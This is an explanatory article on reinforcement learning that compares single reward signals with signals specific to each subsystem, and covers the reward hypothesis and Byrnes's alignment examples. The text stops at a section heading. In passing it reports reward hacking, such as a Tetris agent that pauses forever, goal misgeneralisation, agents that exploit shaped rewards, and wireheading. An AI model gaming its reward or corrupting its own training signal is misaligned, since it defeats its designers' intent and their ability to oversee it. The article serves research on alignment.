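# Single and subsystem-specific reward signals in reinforcement learning, and the goals agents learn from them

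## What are reward functions and reward signals, and which parts of an agent do they train?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Whatever the agent acts on is its environment. The reward is a number. For example, a program learning chess might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 after every other move, without being told which of its moves were good. Psychologists and neuroscientists use much of the same mathematics to describe how animals learn from food, pain and other events that matter to them.

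Most textbook agents receive one reward number at each moment, and that number trains every part of the agent that learns from reward. A designer could instead send different numbers to different parts, so that a robot's delivery planner learns from one and its battery manager learns from another. Some researchers think animal brains do something similar. They disagree about whether AI systems built that way would be safer or would contain parts that work against one another.

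### A worked example

Murphy's (2025) survey *Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the basic quantities with a column of five squares. The agent stands on one of the three middle squares, numbered 1, 2 and 3 from top to bottom, and moves one square up or down at each step. The episode ends when it reaches the top or bottom square. Moving into the bottom square gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0.

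The square the agent occupies is the state, and its move is the action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness; "always move down" is a policy, and in this world the best one. To compare policies we need a measure of how well they do over time, and the usual measure is the discounted return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

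G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose the discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, is 0.9. An agent that goes straight down from square 1 receives the rewards 0, 0 and 1, so its return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. The return is 0.9 from square 2 and 1 from square 3. The value function V(s) gives the expected return from each state s under a given policy, so these three numbers are the values of the squares under "always move down". Moving from square 1 to square 2 earns no reward, but both squares have a positive value because the agent receives a reward of 1 later.

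The choice of γ changes which behaviour is best. If γ is 0, only the final move into the bottom square has any value, so an agent on square 2 has no reason to prefer either direction. If γ is 1, an agent on square 2 loses nothing by going up to square 1 first, since a late reward is worth as much as an early one. If γ is 0.9, the shortest route is best. Murphy notes that the designer has to choose γ, like the reward itself, with the desired behaviour in mind.

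An agent that does not know the layout has to estimate values from experience. In temporal-difference learning, it compares its estimates before and after each move. If it moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, the temporal-difference error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The first two terms are the reward just received plus the discounted value of the new state, and the last is what the agent expected before it moved. This error is the standard form of what neuroscientists call a reward prediction error. The agent then shifts its old estimate by a fraction η of the error, where η is the learning rate:

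V(s) ← V(s) + ηδ

Let all the estimates start at 0, with η = 0.5, and let the agent walk down from square 1 several times. On the first trip nothing changes until the last move, where δ = 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1, and V(3) rises to 0.5. On the second trip the move from square 2 to square 3 gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, although that move earned no reward, and V(2) rises to 0.225. On the third trip V(1) rises too. After many trips V(1), V(2) and V(3) settle near 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and the errors shrink towards zero. On the last move, δ becomes 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. A fully expected reward therefore leaves the estimates unchanged, but if that reward failed to arrive, the error would be −1.

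### From one number to many learning parts

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which earlier actions or internal computations to strengthen or weaken after a reward. In the example, temporal-difference learning handles the temporal part of this problem by spreading value backwards, one step per trip, from the rewarded move to the moves that led there.

A second difficulty is working out which parts of the agent deserve credit for a reward. A robot that delivers a parcel uses its vision, route planning and grip, but a reward of 1 carries no information about which of them deserves the credit. One solution is for each unit in a network to vary its output slightly at random and record what it did. Over many trials, the unit can then detect how its output correlates with the shared reward. Ronald Williams proved in 1992 that a network of simple units of this type improves its average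 reward, even though each unit receives only the shared reward. Learning is slow because each unit's effect on the reward is small compared with the combined effect of all the others. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, is much faster because it uses the network's connections to calculate how each adjustable weight contributed to the output.

So one number can train many parts of an agent and change each one differently. Justifying separate signals takes a further reason, such as evidence that the shared number trains some parts too slowly or towards the wrong thing.

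Many agents split the learning between a critic, which learns the value function, and an actor, which is the policy. Both learn from the same temporal-difference error. When the agent moved down from square 2, the error was 0.45, so the critic raised its estimate for square 2. An actor would also make "down" more likely on that square. The critic's updates tend to move the error towards zero, whereas the actor's updates favour actions that make it positive. According to Murphy, a practical reason for the split is that methods that adjust a policy directly from observed returns get very noisy estimates of which way to adjust it, and subtracting the critic's prediction from the returns reduces the noise.

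This is still training by one reward signal. Two parts can also compute different errors from the same reward because they started with different predictions. So different prediction errors in two regions of a brain or a network do not by themselves establish that the regions receive different rewards.

Some agents also learn a world model, which predicts the next state and reward that follow from an action. Such an agent can plan by running sequences of moves through the model and picking the one with the highest predicted return. In the line of squares, it might learn that "down" leads from 2 to 3 and that the bottom square gives reward. If someone then told it that the reward had moved to the top square, it could change direction immediately, while an agent with only a table of values would need more trips to adjust.

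The part of the model that predicts states can learn without reward by comparing the observation it predicted with the one that arrives and using the difference as its error. This is self-supervised learning, in which the data supply the right answer. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text in the same way. But engineers also train some world models to predict reward or value, and reward then influences what those models represent. A "global" reward signal trains every part of the agent that learns from reward, but not necessarily the whole agent.

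### Three ways to send reward

Suppose the agent is a delivery robot that drops off parcels at the bottom square, and the top square now holds a battery charger. The designer has at least these options.

| Arrangement | Example | What the learning parts receive | Type of signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number sent to every part | 1 for reaching the drop-off square | The same reward | Global |
| Several terms added into one number, then sent to every part | 1 for reaching the drop-off plus 1 for reaching the charger | The same total | Global |
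| Different numbers sent to different parts | 1 for reaching the drop-off, sent only to a delivery module; 1 for reaching the charger, sent only to a charging module | A separate reward for each module | Subsystem-specific |

Designers very often add several terms together into one reward, which is easy to mistake for using several reward signals. Murphy describes two such additions. Exploration bonuses encourage the agent to try actions it has rarely tried before, and reward shaping adds a term F to reward progress when the real reward comes too seldom to learn from. But a football-playing agent that earns extra reward for touching the ball might learn to touch it repeatedly and never try to win. The best policy stays the same if the added term has the form F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any score that the designer gives to states. Along any route, each later step subtracts the Φ that the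 previous step added, so only the scores at the start and the end remain, and the score at the end is zero by convention.

The learner gets a single number, however many reward terms are added together. A total of 0.5 might come from a delivery worth 1 and a collision worth −0.5, or from an exploration bonus of 0.5 on an uneventful step, and the learner cannot distinguish the two from the total alone. Summing changes what the signal measures, but every part of the agent still trains on it, so the signal remains global.

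With the summed reward and γ = 0.9, the robot's best move from square 1 is to the charger, so the value of square 1 is 1. With separate rewards, the charging module also gives square 1 a value of 1, but the delivery module gives it 0.81 because the drop-off is three moves away. The two modules' highest-valued moves are in opposite directions, so the agent needs an arbitrator, a procedure that picks one action when the modules' best actions differ. An agent trained on the summed reward doesn't need one here, because it has a single value for each move and takes the move with the larger value.

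Whether a single number can express everything a designer might want is a separate question from which parts of an agent should learn from it. A reward that perfectly expressed the designer's wishes could still train some component poorly, and an agent could have many reward signals that all measured the wrong things.

### Reward functions, reward signals and goals

The reward function is the rule that assigns the numbers, for instance "1 for entering the bottom square, otherwise 0". It may be code written by a programmer, another learned model, or a person pressing a button. The reward signal is the number the learner receives from this rule at each step. On a walk down from square 1, the signal is 0, 0, then 1. Engineers usually treat the reward function as part of the environment, even when the circuit that computes it is inside the robot, because it defines the task and the agent should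 not be able to change it at will.

Textbooks often say that the reward defines the agent's goal, meaning the goal of the problem the designer has set. For safety, the sense of "goal" that matters is what the trained agent in fact steers towards. In the original five squares, an agent that always heads down and an agent that looks for the rewarded square collect the same rewards, so the signal does not distinguish between them. If the designer moves the reward to the top, only the first agent walks the wrong way. Nor does the update rule require the agent to represent reward. It adjusts estimates and action probabilities, and a designer can switch the reward off after training and the agent will go on behaving as it learned to. How often trained agents end up with goals that differ from their reward is an empirical question.

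The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, separates two requirements for giving an artificial general intelligence (AGI) the motivations its designers intended. Outer alignment means that the reward function gives high reward for what the designer wants and low reward for what the designer does not want. Inner alignment means that the agent's goal matches the reward function. In the kind of agent Byrnes has in mind, this means that the learned value function rates a plan according to the reward it would actually bring.

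One of his examples of a badly specified objective is a program that learned to survive in Tetris by pausing the game forever. This was an outer alignment failure, because the program did what its training measured and the measure was wrong. The agent that walks down after the reward has moved up is an inner alignment failure, or goal misgeneralisation, because it competently pursues something that matched the reward only in training.

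Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world, as nearly all those in the research literature do. A reward function can also depend on what the agent is thinking, as when curiosity is rewarding or when a tool that inspects the agent's internal workings feeds into its reward. Byrnes says that inner and outer failures are sometimes hard to distinguish for rewards of that kind. A reward function's inputs are independent of where its output goes, so one that depends on an agent's thoughts can still send a single number to every part of the agent.

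### Learning within a lifetime and selection by evolution

This vocabulary is harder to apply to animals because two processes shaped them. Within a lifetime, an animal learns from rewards such as the taste of food when it is hungry. Over many generations, natural selection favoured genomes whose carriers left more offspring, and those genomes build the innate drives that make food rewarding. No animal receives its number of descendants as a reward signal, but a sweet taste is immediate and, for most of our ancestors, was a fair guide to nutrition.

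Engineers have built similar two-level systems. An outer search proposes reward functions, trains an agent on each and scores the agents by the designer's standard. The highest-scoring reward function sometimes differs from that standard, because an agent with limited time and information may score higher when it is trained on a signal that is easier to learn from.

Byrnes warns that "inner" and "outer" can refer to either level. The terms come from a 2019 paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which he associates with a scenario where an automated search, in the role of evolution, produces the whole agent. He reuses them for learning within a lifetime, in an agent whose reward function people have written. A person whose taste for sugar ruins their health is an example of inner failure if we treat reproductive success as the training objective, because the person's goals do not match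 it. The same case is an outer failure if we treat the innate liking for sweetness as the reward function, because the reward measures the wrong thing.

The distinction also bears on how many reward signals a brain should have. Natural selection in effect scores a whole organism by one quantity, its reproductive success. The organism need not learn from only one quantity, because a genome that builds a dozen reward signals is scored the same way as a genome that builds one.

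## Can one reward number express every goal?

A designer who trains an agent on one reward signal has to turn the goal into a number for each step. The reward hypothesis is the claim that this is always possible. Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, stated it in 2004, saying that we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected total of a scalar (single-number) reward.

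In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made a different claim in *Reward is enough*, proposing that intelligence and its associated abilities arise in the service of maximising reward. One of their examples is an agent that receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn to recognise pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help and build a company.

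The reward hypothesis is about which goals a reward can express, and "reward is enough" is about which abilities an agent develops by pursuing one. The pebble collector might become intelligent even if some other goal had no reward function, and every goal might have a reward function even if the pursuit of reward didn't explain every ability. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) link the two ideas through John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Anyone who accepts both this definition and the reward hypothesis should conclude that solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI. Neither hypothesis specifies which parts of an agent should train on the reward, which is the subject of Byrnes's reply to Silver and colleagues.

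### The conditions a goal must meet

Murphy remarks that whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means. Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference between histories, which are sequences of an agent's observations and actions. Because environments can be random, the preference also has to cover gambles, such as a coin toss between two histories. One policy is better than another if, from some point onwards, it always produces the preferred distribution of histories.

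Bowling and colleagues then prove that a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's most recent experience, can represent such a preference if and only if the preference meets five conditions, provided that the discount factor may vary from step to step. Four of the conditions come from the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Bowling and colleagues added the fifth, which concerns time.

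Completeness means that for any two options, the person holding the goal either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Being indifferent is different from being unable to compare the options. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and a banana will take the apple if a coin comes with it, but someone who cannot compare a more just verdict with a more merciful one may still be unable to choose after a slight improvement to either. A single reward number cannot represent this inability to compare, because given any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal.

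Transitivity means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Suppose a designer compares routes on speed, safety and energy use, and prefers whichever route wins on two of the three. Route A is the fastest, then B, then C. Route B is the safest, then C, then A. Route C uses the least energy, then A, then B. The designer therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and no assignment of one number to each route can match those preferences. Bowling and colleagues think no coherent goal contains such a cycle.

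Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which one is better. Goals with a limit on an average can break this condition. Suppose a robot should make as many deliveries as possible while using at most 10 units of energy a day on average. Plan A makes 5 deliveries a day and uses 10 units, while plan B makes 8 and uses 12. A is better because B breaks the limit. Now suppose the robot tosses a coin each morning and stays at home on heads, using no energy. Plan A then averages 2.5 deliveries and 5 units, and plan B averages 4 deliveries and 6 units. Both are within the limit, so B is now better. Bowling and colleagues use an example with the same structure to show that constrained problems, in which an agent maximises one average while keeping another within bounds, can fall outside the reward hypothesis.

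Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A strict safety priority violates it. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) considers an outcome so bad that any chance of it outweighs every other consideration. If a crash is such an outcome, a gamble between a good day and a crash is worse than a mediocre safe day whenever the probability of crashing is above zero, and better when it is zero, so no probability makes the two equally good.

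A large penalty for crashing is not equivalent to this preference. If a crash has a reward of −1,000,000, a one-in-ten-million chance of crashing lowers the expected reward by 0.1, so a robot will accept that risk for a delivery worth 1. For any finite list of policies, some penalty is large enough to rank them all correctly, but no finite penalty does so in every environment. Shakerinava and colleagues show that this preference needs a reward with two entries, one for safety and one for everything else. The agent compares policies on the safety entry first and uses the other only to break ties. This is a lexicographic ordering, like the order of words in a dictionary. A designer may not want it, because the agent would give up any number of deliveries for the slightest reduction in the risk of a crash.

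The four conditions so far are enough for a single number, provided that the number may depend on the agent's whole past. The reward for each step is then the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. Calculating it could require a complete memory of that history. The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, removes the need for this memory. It makes the utility of a history that begins with step t and continues with h equal to

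u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t), between 0 and 1, is its discount factor. The same step before two different continuations adds the same reward to both and multiplies the difference between them by γ(t). So an early step can weaken a preference between continuations, or erase it, but it can't reverse it. A person who wants fish on one day and meat on the other, in either order, breaks the condition, because eating fish today makes meat better tomorrow and eating meat today makes fish better.

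A single reward number also fails to express some goals that penalise variability. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. Its score is the average total minus four times the variance. If it always chooses 1, the average is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so it scores 0.5. If it chooses the opposite of what it first received, the total is always 1, so it scores 1. The better policy depends on remembering the first number, and they note that adding such information to the state solves the problem.

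Experiments by Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others found that people often violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that behavior and goals are separate matters, and that their theorem applies to goals that someone can state rationally. This reply defends the theorem, but it doesn't show how many human goals meet the conditions.

### A task that no Markov reward can express

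In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had earlier studied this question in terms of behaviour. They imagine a designer, Alice, who uses a reward function to convey a task to a learning agent, Bob. One way for Alice to define the task is to list the acceptable policies. A reward function expresses the task if every acceptable policy has a higher value than every unacceptable one. In the stricter version, the acceptable policies must also have equal value.

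One of their inexpressible tasks is to choose each of two actions in exactly one of two states. For instance, suppose a robot passes through room 1 and then room 2, each with a left and a right lever, and has to pull a left lever in one room and a right lever in the other. Its four policies are LR, RL, LL and RR, and only the first two are acceptable. If the reward depends only on the current room and lever, the returns are

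LR = r₁(L) + r₂(R)
RL = r₁(R) + r₂(L)
LL = r₁(L) + r₂(L)
RR = r₁(R) + r₂(R)

The returns LR and RL together contain the same four rewards as LL and RR, so LR + RL = LL + RR. If LR and RL each return 1, then LL and RR add up to 2, and at least one of these unacceptable policies does at least as well as the acceptable ones. This happens whatever the rewards are, and discounting doesn't change it because it multiplies both of the rewards for room 2 by the same factor.

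The task becomes easy to express if the state records which lever the robot pulled in room 1, because the reward can then be 1 for pulling the other kind in room 2. So the difficulty comes from combining a single reward number with a state that omits information the reward must depend on. In the framework of Bowling and colleagues, this task violates temporal γ-indifference for the same reason as the fish and meat example.

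Other tasks on the list have a similar structure. "Always move in the same direction" is inexpressible in a grid where the state is the agent's position, because the reward for moving up from one square cannot depend on what the policy does on the others. A reward also cannot separate an acceptable policy from an unacceptable one if they differ only in a state the agent never reaches. This case is less troubling because the two policies produce identical histories, and Bowling and colleagues do not count a preference between them as a goal about outcomes.

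Abel and colleagues also tested how common the problem is. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting of several small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, rewards could express some of the sets but not all. The expressible share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets may not resemble the tasks people care about, so these shares don't estimate how often designers will meet the problem. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function for a given environment or reports that none exists, and showed that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward function works in all of them.

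Giving the agent more memory makes learning harder. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, note that Markov rewards are popular largely because they suit existing algorithms. Dynamic programming, for example, calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it, and works only if the state contains everything relevant. The number of possible histories grows rapidly with their length, so an agent that has to distinguish all of them will rarely see the same one twice.

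### Weighted sums and single runs

The delivery robot's summed reward is an example of scalarisation, which combines several objectives into one number, usually with a weighted sum. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) responded to Silver and colleagues in *Scalar reward is not enough*, objecting that a weighted sum makes some reasonable compromises impossible to select.

Suppose three policies are scored on deliveries and repairs. A scores (10, 0), B scores (0, 10) and C scores (4, 4). If deliveries have a weight of w and repairs a weight of 1 − w, the weighted sums are 10w for A, 10(1 − w) for B and 4 for C. For any w, the sum for A or B is at least 5, so C never has the highest sum. Yet a customer who needs some deliveries and some repairs in every run would choose C, because A makes no repairs and B makes no deliveries.

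None of the three policies beats another on both objectives, so all three are on the Pareto front. Policy C is below the straight line between A and B, in a part of the front that Vamplew and colleagues call concave. A weighted sum never selects points there. If C scored (6, 6) instead, it would be above the line and equal weights would select it.

This objection fails if only averages matter. A robot that tosses a coin at the start of each run and follows A on heads and B on tails averages (5, 5), which is better than C on both objectives, so the weighted sum is right to reject C. If every run matters, the coin toss doesn't help, because each run still leaves one objective at zero. The table compares three ways of scoring the policies.

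| Policy | Average scores | Weighted sum, equal weights | Lower score in each run, averaged over runs | Lower of the two average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (0, 10) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss between A and B | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The customer who needs both objectives met in every run can use the fourth column. The designer can still express this goal as a single reward by giving the agent the lower of its two totals at the end of each run. This reward is not a weighted sum, and it is Markov only if the state includes the running totals, but an agent that maximises it will choose C. The example of A, B and C therefore shows a limit of weighted sums, not of scalar rewards in general.

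The last column is for someone who wants the two averages to be balanced over many runs, perhaps because deliveries and repairs benefit different people. This person strictly prefers the coin toss to both A and B, which violates independence. No reward whose expected value the agent maximises can express that preference, because the expected reward of the coin toss is halfway between those of A and B and so cannot be higher than both.

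Vamplew and colleagues further argue that separate rewards make it easier for a designer to change priorities. An agent that learns from a weighted sum sees only the total, so it has to learn again if the designer later doubles the weight on repairs. An agent that receives both numbers can learn good policies for many weightings in advance and switch between them. This advantage in learning and adapting would remain even if a single number could express every weighting. Vamplew and colleagues also argue that agents with several explicit objectives would be safer.

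Silver and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They wrote that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. They considered methods for several objectives to be specialised, and expected a solution to the general problem of maximising one reward to cover the special cases. Vamplew and colleagues argue that vector methods are the more general ones, because a single reward is just a vector with one entry. They are right mathematically, but this doesn't show that any particular goal needs the more general methods.

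### Goals that cannot be compared

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) criticize completeness. They list the reward hypothesis among three assumptions that they think the field takes too much for granted. Some philosophers hold that values such as happiness and justice cannot be compared, and it is hard to say how to measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast in the same units. A designer who writes a reward function has to put such things on one scale, even if there is no right way to do so.

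Silver and colleagues had given the natural reply three years earlier, that a scalar can encode trade-offs. A hospital with a fixed budget has to divide it between treatments, and any division implies a rate of exchange between their benefits. An agent that has to act must also make trade-offs, so it may as well make them consistently.

But a reward can encode a trade-off even when that trade-off is wrong or no correct one exists. If two options are incomparable, a reward function still ranks one above the other or treats them as exactly equal, and the agent acts on that with no sign that the designer had no view. The designer might prefer the agent to ask a person in such cases. The designer can reward asking, but must then decide how large that reward should be relative to the others, which is another trade-off. So the reply works for people who know the rate at which they would trade one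 goal for another, but it doesn't help those who deny that such a rate exists.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* also objects to independence, which rules out some attitudes to risk. The usual example is the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each option, so independence requires the same choice in both. Independence still allows ordinary caution, since each extra million can count for less than the last. Whether the Allais pattern is a goal or a mistake remains disputed, and it counts against the reward hypothesis only if it is a goal.

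A follow-up paper, *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), argues that completeness fails for evolved organisms because grass and grasshoppers have different ways of living that can't be ranked against each other, and because organisms try to persist well enough instead of maximising anything. This argument is weaker than the one from values. A single animal could have complete preferences even if two species can't be ranked. A "well enough" standard is also compatible with completeness, since a rule that gives a reward of 1 for surviving and 0 for dying ranks every outcome, with many ties.

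Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan do not recommend giving up reward. They ask designers to know what the five conditions exclude and to stay open to other ways of describing goals. Abel and Ho compare a reward function to a sentence, with the numbers as its form and the preferences they express as its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and doubling every reward leaves the preferences unchanged. A designer can ask which preferences any given notation can express.

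### Expressing a goal and learning from it

All these results concern whether a reward function exists that ranks policies or outcomes correctly. They provide little evidence about whether an agent can learn from it. Abel, Dabney and colleagues distinguish between using reward to define a task and using it to leave a trail of "bread crumbs" that helps an agent learn the task, as reward shaping does. They choose to study only the first.

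Vamplew and colleagues cite work in which a learning agent did better after its designers split the main reward into several rewards correlated with it. The extra signals help the agent learn, much as the taste of food helps an animal, whether or not one number could express the goal.

Conversely, a goal that needs two numbers does not have to be divided among an agent's parts. In the safety example, every part could learn from both the safety entry and the other entry, with one rule for comparing them.

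A reward can express a goal exactly and still be a poor training signal for one part of an agent. For the delivery robot, a reward of 1 for each parcel delivered may express exactly what its owner wants. Suppose the gripper works perfectly but the route planner gets lost on nine trips out of ten. The gripper then receives 0 on nine trips where it made no mistake, and it will need many trips to learn that its grip was not the problem. A reward for holding the parcel securely, sent only to the gripper, would be accurate feedback on the grip in all ten trips. But it would not express the owner's goal, because the robot could earn it in full by standing still with the parcel in its grip.

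## Why might different parts of an agent need different reward signals?

In the first two cases in Byrnes's *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), a reward signal that trains one part of an agent well trains another part to do the wrong thing, and more training would not help. By contrast, a gripper that shares its reward with a poor route planner gets noisy feedback, but enough training will average out the noise.

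### A bird that has to practise

Byrnes gives the example of designing a songbird's brain. The brain has an innate circuit that scores how good a song sounds, and the bird uses reinforcement learning to choose its actions. The bird should learn to sing well and divide its time sensibly between practising and activities such as foraging, practising more the worse it sings.

Byrnes gives no numbers, but some made-up ones make the conflict easier to see. Let q be the quality of a song, from 0 to 1. The bird's songs now average 0.2, and a session of foraging brings a reward of 0.5. Assume for now that the bird prefers whichever activity currently brings more reward.

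Suppose a songbird's reward for a practice session is q, the score of the song it sings. The part of the brain that controls the notes then learns to produce better songs, because a song that scores 0.3 brings more reward than the average of 0.2, and one that scores 0.1 brings less. But foraging brings 0.5, so the bird never practises. If the reward is 1 − q instead, practice brings 0.8 on average and the bird does practise, but it learns to sing worse, because the song that scored 0.1 now brings 0.9 and the one that scored 0.3 brings 0.7.

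Byrnes solves this by sending the two numbers to different parts of the brain. The motor part, which controls the notes, receives q, and the part that allocates time receives 1 − q. The bird then practises and improves, and it goes back to foraging when q passes 0.5. If that is too early to stop, the designer can multiply the 1 − q signal by 5. Practice then gives more reward than foraging until q reaches 0.9, where 5 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.5.

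Adding the two numbers does not work, because their sum is 1 for every song. A fixed bonus for practising gets the bird to start but never to stop. If the reward for practice is q + 0.4, it starts at 0.6 and rises as the song improves.

| Reward for a practice session | Effect on the song | Effect on the bird's time |
|---|---|---|
| q to both parts | Would improve with practice | Never practises |
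| 1 − q to both parts | Gets worse | Practises |
| q + (1 − q) to both parts | Does not improve | Always practises |
| q + 0.4 to both parts | Improves | Always practises |
| q to the motor part, 1 − q to the part that allocates time | Improves | Practises until q passes 0.5 |

Byrnes also considers rewarding the rate at which q improves. He rejects this because a bird that sings badly and improves very slowly should keep practising but would find practice unrewarding. If a session raises q from 0.20 to 0.21, the reward is 0.01, compared with 0.5 for foraging. Even improving from 0.2 to a perfect 1 would give a total reward of only 0.8, less than two sessions of foraging. A designer could multiply the reward by 100, so that a gain of 0.01 gives a reward of 1, but a poor singer that stopped improving for a while would still receive 0 and give up.

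Another option is to attach the reward to the thought "I want to be able to sing well", much as the thought of getting out of debt can motivate an adult. Byrnes doubts that most birds can have this thought. Even if they could, the genome would need a way to find it among everything the brain has learned and mark it as desirable. He also mentions rewriting the bird's memories after each session so that practice seems more rewarding than it was, but doubts that anyone could build this without side effects.

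A single reward that Byrnes does not discuss comes closer. Let m be the recent average of q, and let the reward for each practice song be (1 − m) + (q − m). When m is 0.2, the average reward for practice is 0.8, so the bird practises. A song that scores 0.3 gets a reward of 0.9 and one that scores 0.1 gets 0.7, so the song improves. The average reward falls as m rises, so the bird eventually stops practising. Both parts receive the same number, so a short-sighted bird does not strictly need two signals.

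A far-sighted bird could exploit this reward. Improving from 0.2 to 0.3 earns an extra 0.1 once but lowers the reward for every later practice session by 0.1, so in the long run the bird does best by continuing to sing badly. With separate signals, the part that controls the notes gains only from good singing, even though another part gains from bad singing. Preventing this exploit is a better reason to separate the signals than the conflict between q and 1 − q alone.

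Byrnes believes that evolution found the two-signal design. Chen and Goldberg (2020), in *Actor-critic reinforcement learning in the songbird*, report that an unexpectedly good note activates a singing bird's dopamine neurons much as unexpected juice activates those of a thirsty monkey. A reader of the post replied that evolution can tune the strength of each signal over millions of birds in a fairly stable environment, whereas an AI designer may have neither advantage. The factor of 5 above needs such tuning, because if food became scarcer and foraging gave a reward of 1 instead of 0.5, the bird would stop practising at q = 0.8. Byrnes accepted that AI designers might not be able to copy evolution's design safely.

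### Wishful thinking

In the second case, a designer rebuilds a human brain so that one rule trains all of it. Whenever something very bad happens, backpropagation adjusts connections throughout the brain to make the bad signal less likely in similar situations. Ned, who has this brain, goes camping in the outback. He wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him.

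The rule makes camping in the outback less appealing to Ned, as the designer intended. But it also makes him less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and makes his visual system less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider. The rule produces all three changes because each one makes the bad signal less likely.

Suppose Ned's visual system assigns probability p to the shape being a spider, and his alarm circuit delivers a reward of −10p. If training lowers p from 0.9 to 0.1, the reward rises from −9 to −1, even though the spider is just as close. If the visual system is instead trained by prediction, and Ned looks again and sees eight legs, the prediction error raises p.

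This problem arises because the reward depends on the output of the same part that it trains. Many AI systems don't have this dependence. Programs that learn Atari games from the screen image train their visual layers on the score, which the game calculates. A program that fails to detect the ball loses points, so its vision improves. If a bite were the only bad signal Ned could receive, failing to recognise spiders would lower his reward too. Byrnes said in a comment that he had wanted an example in which interpretations of the world affect the reward, and called it more or less a version of wireheading.

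According to Byrnes, brains avoid wishful thinking because many of their parts are not trained on the main reward. He thinks that low-level perception learns only by prediction, and that the brainstem and hypothalamus, which calculate the reward, do not learn at all. If they learned to maximise the reward, they could do it by calculating a higher number.

Protecting the visual system would not stop Ned from keeping his eyes shut, because opening them is an action, and the part of his brain that chooses actions still learns from the main reward. Byrnes suggests that some higher sensory areas receive a separate reward for noticing important things, whether good or bad. This reward could counteract the urge to look away.

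The songbird has two parts that both learn from reward but need different rewards. Ned's misclassified spider supports a different conclusion, that his visual system needs a training signal that isn't a reward. An agent whose perception learned only by prediction would avoid his mistake, even if all its other parts shared one global reward signal.

### Predicting and acting

Byrnes connects Ned's problem with Abram Demski's *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019). One of Demski's examples of credit assignment going wrong is a type of program that John Holland began to develop in the 1970s, in which many small rules exchanged money. A rule that produced a good output received money and passed some of it back to the rules that had activated it. Some rules became parasitic, accumulating money by activating useful rules without contributing anything themselves.

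Demski argues that predicting is easier to learn than acting. A learner can correct a prediction by comparing it with the observation that follows, but the reward that follows an action doesn't show which earlier action deserves the credit or what a different action would have brought. Demski calls this difference the "gradient gap", where a gradient is a direction in which to adjust the strategy. The usual way to close the gap is to learn to predict future reward, then use those predictions to train actions, as actor-critic methods do.

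The result is a two-layer agent, with an epistemic system that learns what is true and an instrumental system that learns what to do. Demski writes that the epistemic system has to be "incorruptible", and the column of squares shows why. When the critic's estimates are accurate, moving up from square 2 to square 1 gives an error of 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171, so the actor learns not to make that move. If the critic could raise its estimate for square 1 from 0.81 to 2, the same move would give an error of 0.9 × 2 − 0.9 = 0.9, and the actor would learn to move away from the reward.

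The critic and the actor share one reward signal, so keeping the critic from overestimating future reward requires a different learning rule, not a second reward signal.

Demski is dissatisfied with the split, finding it odd that an agent needs two kinds of update. He also points out that practical concerns should influence what an agent learns to predict, since its processing power is limited and should go to things that matter. But if reward determines what the epistemic system attends to, it may also distort the system's beliefs. One suggestion from the online discussion is to allow some of this influence while making it difficult for reward to corrupt those beliefs outright.

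Demski describes this part of his argument as intuitive and conjectural, and mentions methods that do not need the split. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from returns, need no critic, but the agent has to meet the same situations many times. Evolution also works without prediction, because each genome's reproductive success is itself the feedback. So the split makes learning to act more practical, but he has not shown that all learning requires it.

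### Could a far-sighted agent or a better reward solve the problem?

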